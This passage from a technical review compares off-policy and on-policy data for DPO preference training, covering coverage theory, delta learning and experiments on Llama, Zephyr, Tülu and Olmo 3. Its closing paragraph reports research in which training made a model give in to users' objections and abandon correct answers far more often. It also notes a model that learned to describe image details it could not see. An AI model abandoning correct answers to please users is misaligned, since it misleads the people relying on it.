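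Experiments support this kind of transfer. In the multilingual CROCO experiments, pairs written by a different model still produced gains, though smaller ones than the model's own pairs. Mouiche and Bahi found that in some gated runs with LLaMA-7B, even the rejected answers became slightly more likely. They attribute this to features the rejected answers share with the chosen ones, because the upward push on the chosen answers outweighed the weakened downward push on the rejected ones.

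Features that recur across many pairs, such as layout, tone or a habit of checking each step, should transfer most easily because their small effects on the model add up. A fact that appears in only one answer is not reinforced in this way. A model can also learn a habit without the ability behind it. In Chen and colleagues' pilot experiment, LLaVA seems to have learned from a stronger model to include details that it could not see.

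## How many more comparisons does off-policy learning need?

DPO's weight on a pair limits what a policy learns from an answer in the data. A separate problem is that the data may not contain any useful answers. Suppose a source produces the ideal answer to a prompt once in 1,000 draws on average. A batch of 1,000 pairs holds 2,000 answers, so it contains the ideal one about twice on average, and roughly one batch in seven doesn't contain it. If training on the first batch raises the source's rate to once in 10, the next 1,000 pairs contain the ideal answer about 200 times.

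Researchers describe this difference in terms of coverage, which is how well the answers in the data represent those the ideal policy would give. One simple measure starts with the ratio of the ideal policy's probability of giving an answer to the source's probability of giving it. If the ideal policy gives an answer half the time and the source gives it once in 1,000 draws, the ratio is 500. The coverage number C is the largest such ratio over all answers, so a high C means poor coverage.

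*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes single-policy coverage, which limits this ratio only for the ideal policy, from all-policy coverage, which limits it for every policy that training could produce. All-policy coverage requires a far more varied data set.

### What fixed pairs leave open

Song, Swamy and colleagues proved in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) that DPO needs all-policy coverage to guarantee that it approaches the ideal policy. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. Both methods learn from the same fixed comparisons, so extra labels do not explain the difference.

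Their proof rests on an example with three answers. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C zero, and people like A and B equally. The ideal policy is then the reference policy. A policy that gives A and B 0.45 each and C 0.1 also has the correct margin of zero between A and B, so it minimises the DPO loss. No pair contains C, so the loss does not penalise the probability given to C, even though it makes the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy infinite.

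In a real model the divergence would be finite but could still be large. Reinforcement learning would correct this error because the policy would generate C in about one sample in ten, and the KL penalty applies to those samples.

Song and colleagues show that each method falls short of the best possible objective by at most a constant times C × √e, where e is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's answers. For DPO, C covers every policy. If training could produce any policy, C would be at least the number of possible answers, which is 2.5 billion for two-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000. For reinforcement learning, C covers only policies with a KL divergence of at most 2R/β, where R is the largest absolute reward the reward model can give. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is 20 nats.

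Even the smaller C can be enormous, because with these values the best policy for the learned reward could make an answer e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely as before. The theorem is therefore better at distinguishing the two methods than at predicting how well either will do. It also requires the reward model's scores to be bounded. A reward model that gave C an unlimited score would cause the same failure, but developers usually clip or normalise the scores.

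Song and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, keeps the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on new, unlabelled answers from the policy. On a data set of Reddit posts and summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had a win rate of 50.50% with HyPO, compared with 44.39% with DPO, and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69. PPO still did better than HyPO on this task.

However, fixed data do not always require such strong coverage. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) change one line of DPO and prove that the resulting method, χPO, needs only single-policy coverage. χPO adds the χ² divergence to DPO's KL penalty, which penalises a policy much more heavily for making unlikely answers common. If an answer's probability rises from one in a million to 0.1, it adds 0.1 × ln(100,000) = 1.15 to the KL divergence but 0.1²/0.000001 = 10,000 to the χ² divergence,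 before any scaling. Much of DPO's need for coverage therefore comes from its weak penalty.

### Why each round can improve the next

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of on-policy DPO that collects new preferences during training, unlike HyPO and ordinary reinforcement learning. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, a labeller compares them, and DPO trains on the new batch. The reference policy is the original model throughout.

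Their theory uses linear-softmax policies, which have the form

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(θ · φ(x,y)).

Here φ(x,y) is a fixed list of the answer's features, such as whether it contains an example, and θ is the list of weights to learn. The error ε is the distance between the learned weights and the ideal ones. Kim and colleagues assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the labeller is exact. An exact labeller can still prefer the worse answer, but only at the rate given by the true preference probabilities.

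In this setting, C measures how much less the features vary in the data than in the ideal policy's answers. Suppose the only feature is whether an answer contains an example. A pair helps estimate this feature's weight only if exactly one of its answers contains an example. If the ideal policy includes an example half the time, half of its pairs meet this condition. If the source includes an example in one of every 1,000 answers, only 0.2% of its pairs do, so C is about 250. Kim and colleagues take the worst value of C over all policies within a distance R of the ideal one, where R is the limit on how far the starting policy can be from the ideal.

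They prove that, in the worst case, any method restricted to pairs from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons. If another model wrote the answers, that model's coverage replaces C. Learning from off-policy answers can therefore take fewer comparisons than learning from the policy's own, if the other model is closer to the ideal policy.

For on-policy DPO, the full result is the larger of C ln(R/ε) and R²/ε² comparisons, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. The headline figure of about C ln(1/ε) reflects only the first term. At high precision, the number of comparisons still grows as 1/ε², but it is no longer multiplied by C. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and a target error of 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 comparisons offline and about 3,900 on-policy. For an error of 0.01, they give 10 million and 250,000. As the target error shrinks, the on-policy advantage levels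 off at a factor of C/R², which is 40 here.

The saving comes from each batch making the next one more informative. If a round begins at distance r from the ideal weights, its n comparisons reduce the distance to roughly √(C(r)/n), where C(r) is the coverage number at that distance. The smaller distance gives the next batch better coverage. The table applies this rule to batches of 1,000 pairs, starting at a distance of 3, using the upper bound C(r) = e^(2r) and setting the other constants to one.

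| Round | Coverage number at the start | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.034 |

Under the same rule, 3,000 pairs from the starting policy would leave a distance of 0.37, and reaching 0.034 would take about 358,000 pairs. On-policy training also needs at least about C comparisons, because the first batch has to be large enough to start this process. Kim and colleagues suggest making the first and last batches the largest, because coverage is poor at the start and precision matters at the end.

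### Choosing the answers in advance

Better coverage does not require many rounds. Kim and colleagues also designed a sampler that takes half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution calculated before training. They choose this distribution to minimise the largest uncertainty about any answer's reward. In the one-feature case, half of the answers drawn from it would include an example. About 500 of 1,000 pairs drawn from it would then be informative, compared with two from the original source.

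With this sampler, on-policy DPO reaches an error of ε in two rounds of about dR²/ε² comparisons each, where d is the number of features. This formula does not include C, although the error is defined slightly differently here. The first round makes the policy good enough to write informative answers, which the second round uses. The choice of answers therefore matters more than the number of rounds. Half of the best answers in this method are deliberately off-policy.

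The design would be hard to apply to a language model because it requires a known, fixed set of features and a separate calculation for every prompt over all its possible answers. Kim and colleagues test on-policy DPO in their experiments, but not this sampler.

In one of those experiments, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with labels from a separate reward model. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.97% to 39.83%, 43.16% and 45.44% over three on-policy rounds. Three passes over a fixed set of pairs raised it to 41.26%. On Reddit summaries, repeated passes over the first round's pairs soon stopped improving the model and then made it worse, while on-policy training kept improving it.

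These results agree with the theory but do not test the number of comparisons it predicts. The on-policy runs received newly labelled pairs in every round, while the offline runs reused the same pairs. Giving the offline runs an equal number of labelled pairs from the starting policy would have been a fairer test.

### Can new answers help without new labels?

Swamy and colleagues prove that offline and online methods have the same optima, whatever the coverage and however many comparisons there are. This seems to conflict with the coverage proof for DPO, which three of them also worked on. In their online method, a reward model learns from the original comparisons and then labels new answers from the policy.

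If people prefer A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, a reward model and DPO's implicit reward both fit a reward gap of one unit between A and B. With the same β, that gap gives the same policy, so training a separate reward model adds a step without changing the result.

The proof requires exact optimisation and matching classes, so the policies must be able to express the same rewards as the reward models. For DPO, the model must also be able to represent the best policy. The optima that the two methods share can include bad policies. If no pair contains answer C, the comparisons constrain the reward model's score for C no more than they constrain DPO's implicit reward for it. Song and colleagues find a difference between the methods by limiting the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit rewards, so their classes do not match.

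Swamy and colleagues compared online and offline training on Pythia models that summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for both so that only the data differed. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model of the same size picked the best and the worst. GPT-4o preferred the online model's summaries more often, and the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the number of human comparisons grew. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same comparisons.

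They considered five explanations and found evidence against each as a full account:

- On-policy answers might be valuable in themselves. But the reward model's labels come from the original comparisons, so they add no information about what people prefer.
- Offline DPO might fail to stay close to the reference policy, as the coverage proof suggests. But both versions used the same form of penalty, and in earlier work an added KL penalty did not close the whole gap.
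- Extra answers might make a good policy easier to find. But nearly tripling the online training set with new prompts barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. But online training still improved the offline policy when all the original pairs came from one model.
- Reward models might judge unfamiliar answers better. They did, but they also judged familiar ones better, and this explanation does not account for that.

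The experiment with pairs from one model also somewhat supports the first explanation. That model was the starting policy, so the offline pairs were on-policy at the start. Online training from the same starting point only matched offline DPO in this experiment, although it had easily beaten offline DPO with the original, more varied pairs. The labels also came from GPT-4o instead of people, so the source of the answers may not be the only reason the gap closed.

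### Is a reward easier to learn than a policy?

Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, based on the generation-verification gap. A rule for recognising a good summary may be much simpler than a policy for writing one. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best for some simple rule, whereas DPO searches all policies.

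Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that DPO can need many more comparisons than a reward model does. In their example, the reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of about k log(d)/n after n comparisons, while DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n. With 10,000 features, ten of which affect the reward, DPO could need about a hundred times as many comparisons.

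Swamy and colleagues found that, for summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking the best of several samples as a reward model the same size as the policy. This suggests that the rule for judging summaries is fairly simple. They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage when judging was no easier than writing, and tested this in two ways.

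They first limited summaries to two words, and online training improved the offline policy by only about one point. They then replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in order, with a reference summary. A reward model would need the reference summaries to calculate this score, and a policy that had them could copy them. Online training brought no improvement in this experiment.

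Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also have other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed data set covers them better, and coverage theory would also predict a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have labelled new answers poorly because it had no access to the reference summaries.

DPO can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, contrary to one version of the argument for why its implicit rewards are less accurate than a separate reward model's. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this on routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. After training, Pythia-1B's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, yet the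 policy could not write a single correct route.

A policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If correct answers start with a total probability of 10⁻²⁰, the policy can learn to score all of them above the incorrect ones while their total probability stays below 10⁻¹⁵.

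Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on exact wording. Training that raises the reward of one answer may not raise it for another with the same meaning. In their tests, separate reward models did better on paraphrases and translations, but implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. This dependence on wording could explain part of the gap on summaries even if the reward and the policy are equally complex.

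### When the policy cannot fit the preferences

More comparisons do not help if the policy cannot represent the rewards behind them. DPO may then have to fit some comparisons worse to fit others better, and it gives priority to the pairs that appear most often. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how this weighting can make a policy worse even with unlimited, exact labels.

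In their example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and chooses A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make A more likely only by making B, the best answer, less likely. It starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third. The table shows the result with β = 1 when nearly all comparisons are between the same two answers.

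| Pair compared most | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| A and C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| A and B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |

When A and C dominate, DPO correctly learns that A is better than C, but this drives out B. Reinforcement learning with accurate rewards would avoid this mistake because it weighs the gain from A against the loss from B.

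Gopalan and colleagues point out that coverage is excellent in this example, because no answer can become more than three times as likely. All-policy coverage therefore does not guarantee success. Song and colleagues' proof that it is sufficient assumes that DPO has learned nearly correct implicit rewards for the reference policy's answers, and the policy in this example cannot learn them.

A language model is far more flexible than this one-parameter policy, but it still has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. Gopalan and colleagues' method, AuxDPO, adds a trainable correction to each answer's implicit reward to account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. DPO raised accuracy from 25.37% to 27.06%, and AuxDPO raised it to 39.26%.

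New answers do not always solve this problem. Shi and colleagues prove that if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model cannot represent the optimal policy, even online DPO with a carefully chosen sampler can do worse than reinforcement learning. If instead the policy model can represent the optimal policy but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, DPO does at least as well as reinforcement learning. When both models have the same limits, online DPO can outperform both offline DPO and reinforcement learning.

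A larger model doesn't help when no set of scores fits the preferences. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give a simple test that uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that one answer beats another. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, both log-odds are about 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they add, so the log-odds of A beating C must be about 2, which means A wins 88% of the time. If people prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no scores fit all three comparisons, even though everyone could agree that A is best and C is worst.

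Repeated rounds can also fail to settle when preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that iterative DPO can then keep moving from one favourite answer to another.

### Which assumptions matter

The results mostly answer different questions. The most important difference is whether the new answers receive new outside labels.

| Analysis | Labels for new answers | Key assumption | Result |
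|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | None, or scores from a reward model fitted to the original pairs | The reward model's scores are limited, but DPO's implicit rewards are not | DPO needs stronger coverage |
| Kim and colleagues | New and exact in every round | The policy can express the ideal weights | On-policy DPO needs far fewer comparisons |
| Swamy and colleagues | From a reward model fitted to the original pairs | Policies and reward models can express the same rewards | Both methods have the same optima |
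| Gopalan and colleagues | None | The policy cannot express the true rewards | The most frequent pairs can mislead DPO |

Kim and colleagues' on-policy learner gains information because someone labels the answers it now writes. Swamy and colleagues' learner gets no new labels, so any advantage must come from how training uses the original comparisons. A developer who can get more outside labels has a good theoretical reason to use them on answers from the current policy, or from another source with better coverage. Without new labels, the case for generating new answers depends on more specific conditions, such as a reward that is easy to learn or a policy that drifts toward answers the data doesn't cover.

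### When the model supplies the labels

A self-rewarding loop generates new answers in every round, as on-policy DPO does, but its labeller is not exact. Kim and colleagues note that the policy then converges to the labeller's preferences. Better coverage speeds up this convergence, whether or not those preferences are right. In Fu and colleagues' theory, for example, coverage refers to the model's own preferred answer, even if that answer is wrong.

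Random labelling errors shrink the reward gap that DPO learns, while a systematic bias can reverse it. Suppose the better answer should win 88% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. If a labeller reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, the better answer wins about 80%, and DPO learns a gap of 1.4, which is too small but still ranks the answers correctly. If the labeller is biased and picks the worse answer 60% of the time, DPO learns a gap of −0.4, and more comparisons only make the estimate of that wrong value more precise. Kim and colleagues' theorem for training on a reward model's scores also has a separate term for the reward model's own error, which neither more answers nor more rounds can reduce.

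Huang and colleagues also treat wrong labels separately from coverage in their guarantee for G-Zero. The penalty for similar requests is meant to broaden coverage.

A self-judge also changes during training, so the policy's target may keep shifting. Replacing the reference policy adds another risk. Kim and colleagues keep the original model as the reference, but loops such as DICE replace it in every round. A fixed reward is then applied again on top of its earlier effects, as with repeated majority votes, and the policy eventually collapses onto the highest-scoring answer even if the scores are accurate. In Kim and colleagues' chat experiment, REBEL, a method that updates the reference in this way, reached a win rate of 43.81% after three rounds but fell to 42.90% after five. A version that subtracts the reward already learned reached 44.07% in the fifth round and was still improving.

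## When does off-policy data work worse or better in practice?

By the end of 2024, the usual advice was to train on answers from the policy itself. Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy answers made better preference data than off-policy ones, even when they were mediocre. According to Pan and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found that a mismatch between the training answers and the model's own writing hurt DPO more than PPO. Tang and colleagues linked some of DPO's weak results to its lack of on-policy sampling. Later experiments support the advice for some models and contradict it for others.

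### The same data can help one model and not another

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice…?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on off-policy and on-policy preference pairs. The off-policy answers came from UltraFeedback, for which many models had answered each prompt. The on-policy answers came from the model being trained, using the same prompts. PairRM, a separate model that compares answers, ranked every pair, so both sources were judged by the same standard. Each model went through two rounds of DPO, with every combination of the two sources across the rounds. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

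| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

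In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own answers as from UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback's. After one off-policy round, however, Zephyr gained more from its own answers (12.5 points) than from UltraFeedback's (3.0). Two rounds on its own answers left Zephyr below the level it reached after a single off-policy round. Phi-2 did slightly better with off-policy data throughout, but its scores hardly changed, and a win rate near 5% on a test of 805 prompts has a standard error of almost one point.

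Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages of training. In the first, preference injection, the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and rarely writes a good answer, so it benefits from varied answers from other sources. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already writes good answers fairly often and benefits most from high-quality answers. Coverage theory predicts something similar, because a poor policy's samples contain few of the answers it needs to learn.

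They also propose a test for which stage a model is in. For each prompt, a judge compares each of two answers from the policy with each of two from the off-policy set. If the policy's answers win more than half of these comparisons, the model is trained on them; otherwise it is trained on the off-policy set. In theory, the test identifies whether the policy or the off-policy source ranks answers more like an ideal source, which would write each answer with probability proportional to e raised to its reward. If each source gives its own answers a higher probability than the other source's answers, this can be determined by counting wins.

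Before training, Llama's answers won 62% of the comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. The test identified the better source in eight of the nine cases in the table, and in all six cases for two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. It also identified the better source in eight of nine cases with SLiC-HF, another preference loss. In the ninth, Llama's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% after an on-policy round chosen based on the test's result.

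The test measures only which answers the judge prefers, not how diverse they are, so a simpler explanation for most of the results is that models learn more from better answers, whoever wrote them. This explanation also fits the one case where the test failed with DPO. After an on-policy round, Zephyr's answers won 58% of the comparisons, but off-policy data still helped it more. When Sun and colleagues corrected for length, its answers won only 46%.

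However, answer quality doesn't explain all of the results. Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs of answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, these pairs raised Zephyr to only 13.5%, about the same as its own answers did. After an off-policy round, they raised it to 29.3%, more than UltraFeedback's answers did but less than its own did. Sun and colleagues attribute the poor first round to a lack of diversity. But two answers from one model are also likely to be closer in quality than two from different models, so the pairs may have offered too little contrast.

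The three models also differ in size, pretraining and earlier fine-tuning. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences, whereas Zephyr had only had supervised fine-tuning. Answer length is another possible cause. Zephyr's answers initially averaged 824 characters and Llama's 1,924. One off-policy round raised Zephyr's average to 1,903, while one on-policy round raised it to only 1,278. Much of Zephyr's early gain may have come from learning to answer more fully, which it could not learn from its own short answers. Correcting the scores for length would not remove a gain that came from better content. The reversal within Zephyr is better evidence than the comparison between models, because it holds size and pretraining fixed.

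### Author, quality and probability

"Off-policy" is often used for three separate properties of an answer: it came from another source, it is worse than the policy's own answers, or the policy is unlikely to produce it. An answer can have one of these properties without the others. Another model's short refusal may be word for word what the policy would have written. A policy sampled with a lot of randomness can produce answers that it gives a very low probability. A stronger model's answer is usually better than the policy's but less probable under the policy, as in the pilot for OSCAR, where captions from a stronger model led LLaVA to invent more objects.

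Experiments that change which model wrote the data usually change the data's other properties too. In the multilingual CROCO experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B on preference pairs written by aya-3B and otherwise kept their method the same. When they trained on all seven languages together, the largest gain on structured tests was 1.7 points, in Danish, and scores fell slightly in three languages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it matters which model wrote the data, but not how good the data is.

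The experiment does not support such a firm conclusion. Aya-3B scored below EuroLLM-9B in every language, so its answers were probably worse as well as off-policy. Zhang and colleagues also sampled aya-3B at a much lower temperature (0.1, compared with 0.7), so its 64 answers to each prompt probably offered less contrast. Averaged over the seven languages, the gain was only slightly larger with EuroLLM's own answers (0.4 points) than with aya's (0.2), and in Danish aya's answers did better.

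Which model wrote the answers mattered much more when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned EuroLLM on only the highest-scoring answers. Training on EuroLLM's own answers changed its scores by −2.7 to +5.0 points, depending on the language, while training on aya's lowered them by 3.4 to 10.3 points. This kind of fine-tuning makes the model copy everything in an answer, including a weaker model's faults. DPO responds mainly to the difference between two answers, so faults that both share largely cancel.

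Fresh on-policy answers were no better than slightly older ones in this setting. Training EuroLLM on a fixed set of its own answers raised its score on the Danish tests by about 0.6 points, while online training, which generated new answers throughout, left the score within 0.2 points of where it began. However, Zhang and colleagues sampled only 16 answers per prompt in the online version and tried it in only one language.

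### Does the chosen or the rejected answer matter more?

Pan and colleagues varied quality more directly. They collected five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked them with a reward model and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the supervised version of Tülu 3, on different pairings of the answers. Before this training, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 12.7%.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
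|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Second best | 33.6% |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9% |
| Middle | Worst | 26.7% |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8% |

Using the second-worst answer instead of the best as the chosen answer lowered performance by 10.7 points, while using the second-best answer instead of the worst as the rejected answer lowered it by only 2.9. Changing either answer also changes the gap in quality between them, so Pan and colleagues ran further tests to separate the two effects. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, whereas a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were held constant.

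They then replaced some of the pairs with ones whose rejected answers came from the policy. With good chosen answers, replacing 10% of the pairs raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2%. With poor chosen answers, replacing 10% raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. A small number of these pairs may have helped because rejected answers from the policy show faults it actually has. However, with good chosen answers, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6% to 56.7%.

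If the policy writes all the rejected answers and the chosen ones stay fixed, DPO with a small β comes close to ordinary fine-tuning, much as in the simplified version of SPIN. Pan and colleagues confirmed this on UltraFeedback, where this kind of DPO reached 37.6% and fine-tuning on the same chosen answers reached 35.8%. In this setup, the quality of the chosen answers limits what the model can learn.

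The policy can also supply better chosen answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows that, ignoring effects from similar answers, one step of DPO makes an answer more likely if its true win rate against its rivals in the data is higher than the policy's implicit rewards predict. For example, an answer's probability rises if it wins 80% of its comparisons and the predicted rate is 60%. In a simplified model where each answer is a number, making one answer in each pair the best of several samples strengthens the gradient, especially when the policy is far from its target.

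The experiment replaced the chosen answers in UltraFeedback with the highest-scoring samples from the same Tülu model. The resulting model beat one trained on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons. After a second round with new samples, it won 58.6%. The gains are modest and do not isolate the effect of on-policy data, because a reward model selected the new answers and the second-round model trained for longer.

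### Learning from two weaker models

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that pairs written by two weak models can improve a stronger one, so the quality of the chosen answers doesn't always set a ceiling. They generated one answer to each of Tülu 3's 271,000 preference prompts with a small model and another with an even smaller model from the same family. They always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen, without checking whether it was better. They then used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT on these pairs. Before this training, the model averaged 57.2 on eleven tests.

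| Preference data | Chosen author's average | Rejected author's average | Tülu after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Mixed pool | Mixed pool | 63.0 |

The original pairs came from a pool that included models with 70 billion parameters or more, and labelling them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. The best of the cheap sets gave slightly better results than these pairs. However, Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen answers in that set, was not weaker than Tülu in every way, since it scored 63.1% on MATH and Tülu scored 31.2%. The other two sets are clearer evidence that answers from weaker models can improve a stronger one. On school mathematics, Tülu rose from 76.0% to 79.8% after training on answers from two Qwen models that scored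 66.2% and 39.2%.

In an earlier experiment, Geng and colleagues removed all UltraFeedback answers from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the chosen answers in the remaining pairs lowered its average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

In a test with bold headings, a model trained with DPO learned the direction of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers without any limit on how far to go, so it went beyond both. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 headings per answer, and fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal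 numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

### Why the difference can teach more than the answers

Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO's optimum helps explain both results. It reweights the reference policy by how common each answer is among the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones, so the accuracy DPO can reach depends on who writes the rejected answers. Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 76% of the time, and 60% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected answers are correct. Correct answers are then 1.5 times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, and wrong answers are two thirds as common. With β = 1, these ratios raise the policy's accuracy to 88%, well above that of the chosen answers. If the policy itself writes the rejected answers, 76% of them are correct, and the same formula gives an accuracy of 60%, equal to that of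 the chosen answers.

Geng and colleagues prove a related result for a simple classifier that gives yes-or-no labels. Each model is an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between this arrow and the correct one. Let a₀, a_c and a_r be the cosines of this angle for the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher. Training moves the student towards the chosen teacher and away from the rejected one, and it can improve the student if

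(a_c − a_r) × (1 − a₀²) > a₀ × s,

where s measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. With cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the student is right about 80% of the time and the teachers 67% and 56%. The left side is 0.108, so the student can improve if s is below 0.135. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular and s is close to zero.

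Real models make related errors because their training data overlap. If the chosen teacher shares the student's mistakes and the rejected teacher does not, s can be large enough to make the student worse. The theorem also covers only a limited number of training steps, since the teachers' own errors do more damage as training continues.

Not every quality gap between chosen and rejected answers helps. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Tülu's scores rose with the quality gap up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, as rated by GPT-4o, then levelled off. Training on pairs where the 72-billion-parameter model's answer was chosen over one from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model left Tülu worse than before. During those runs, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that the training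 was suppressing good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than Tülu's own.

Geng and colleagues also found that better chosen answers helped little once the model writing them was about as good as the student, which seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results. Both groups started from the same model, but Pan and colleagues saw the largest effect of quality on AlpacaEval 2.0, whereas Geng and colleagues averaged eleven tests and reported the best pairing for each model that wrote chosen answers. In each of Geng and colleagues' pairings, the chosen answers also all came from one model and the rejected answers all came from another, so the same differences recur across many prompts and can add up. In pairs drawn from a mixed pool, the differences may vary from prompt to prompt.

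### Delta learning in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) used this method at full scale on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The model averaged 70.3 over ten tests before this stage. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The largest gains were in mathematics and programming, but the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

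Qwen3-32B averaged 83.2 and beat the student on every test, so the student was not learning from two weaker models. Training the student to imitate the stronger model's good answers made it worse, but pairing those answers with bad ones helped. The Olmo team suggest that imitation failed because the student had already trained on even better reasoning. DPO also made the student more likely to solve competition problems at least once in up to 32 attempts, so it did more than concentrate probability on answers the student already gave often.

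For the version of Olmo 3 without long reasoning, the team first built preference pairs with a newer judge and a pool of newer models. These pairs worked worse than the older Olmo 2 data, probably because nearly all the answers were good and the contrast was too small. The team then made sure that weak models contributed to every prompt, always used the worst answer as the rejected one, and combined these pairs with pairs from the two Qwen models. Larger models also tend to write longer answers, so for ordinary conversation the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

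A model can also learn unwanted differences other than length this way. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models factual questions, waited for a correct answer and then objected to it. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it. The rate was 35% after training on only the pairs of responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and 0.6% when the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs were swapped. Qwen3-32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

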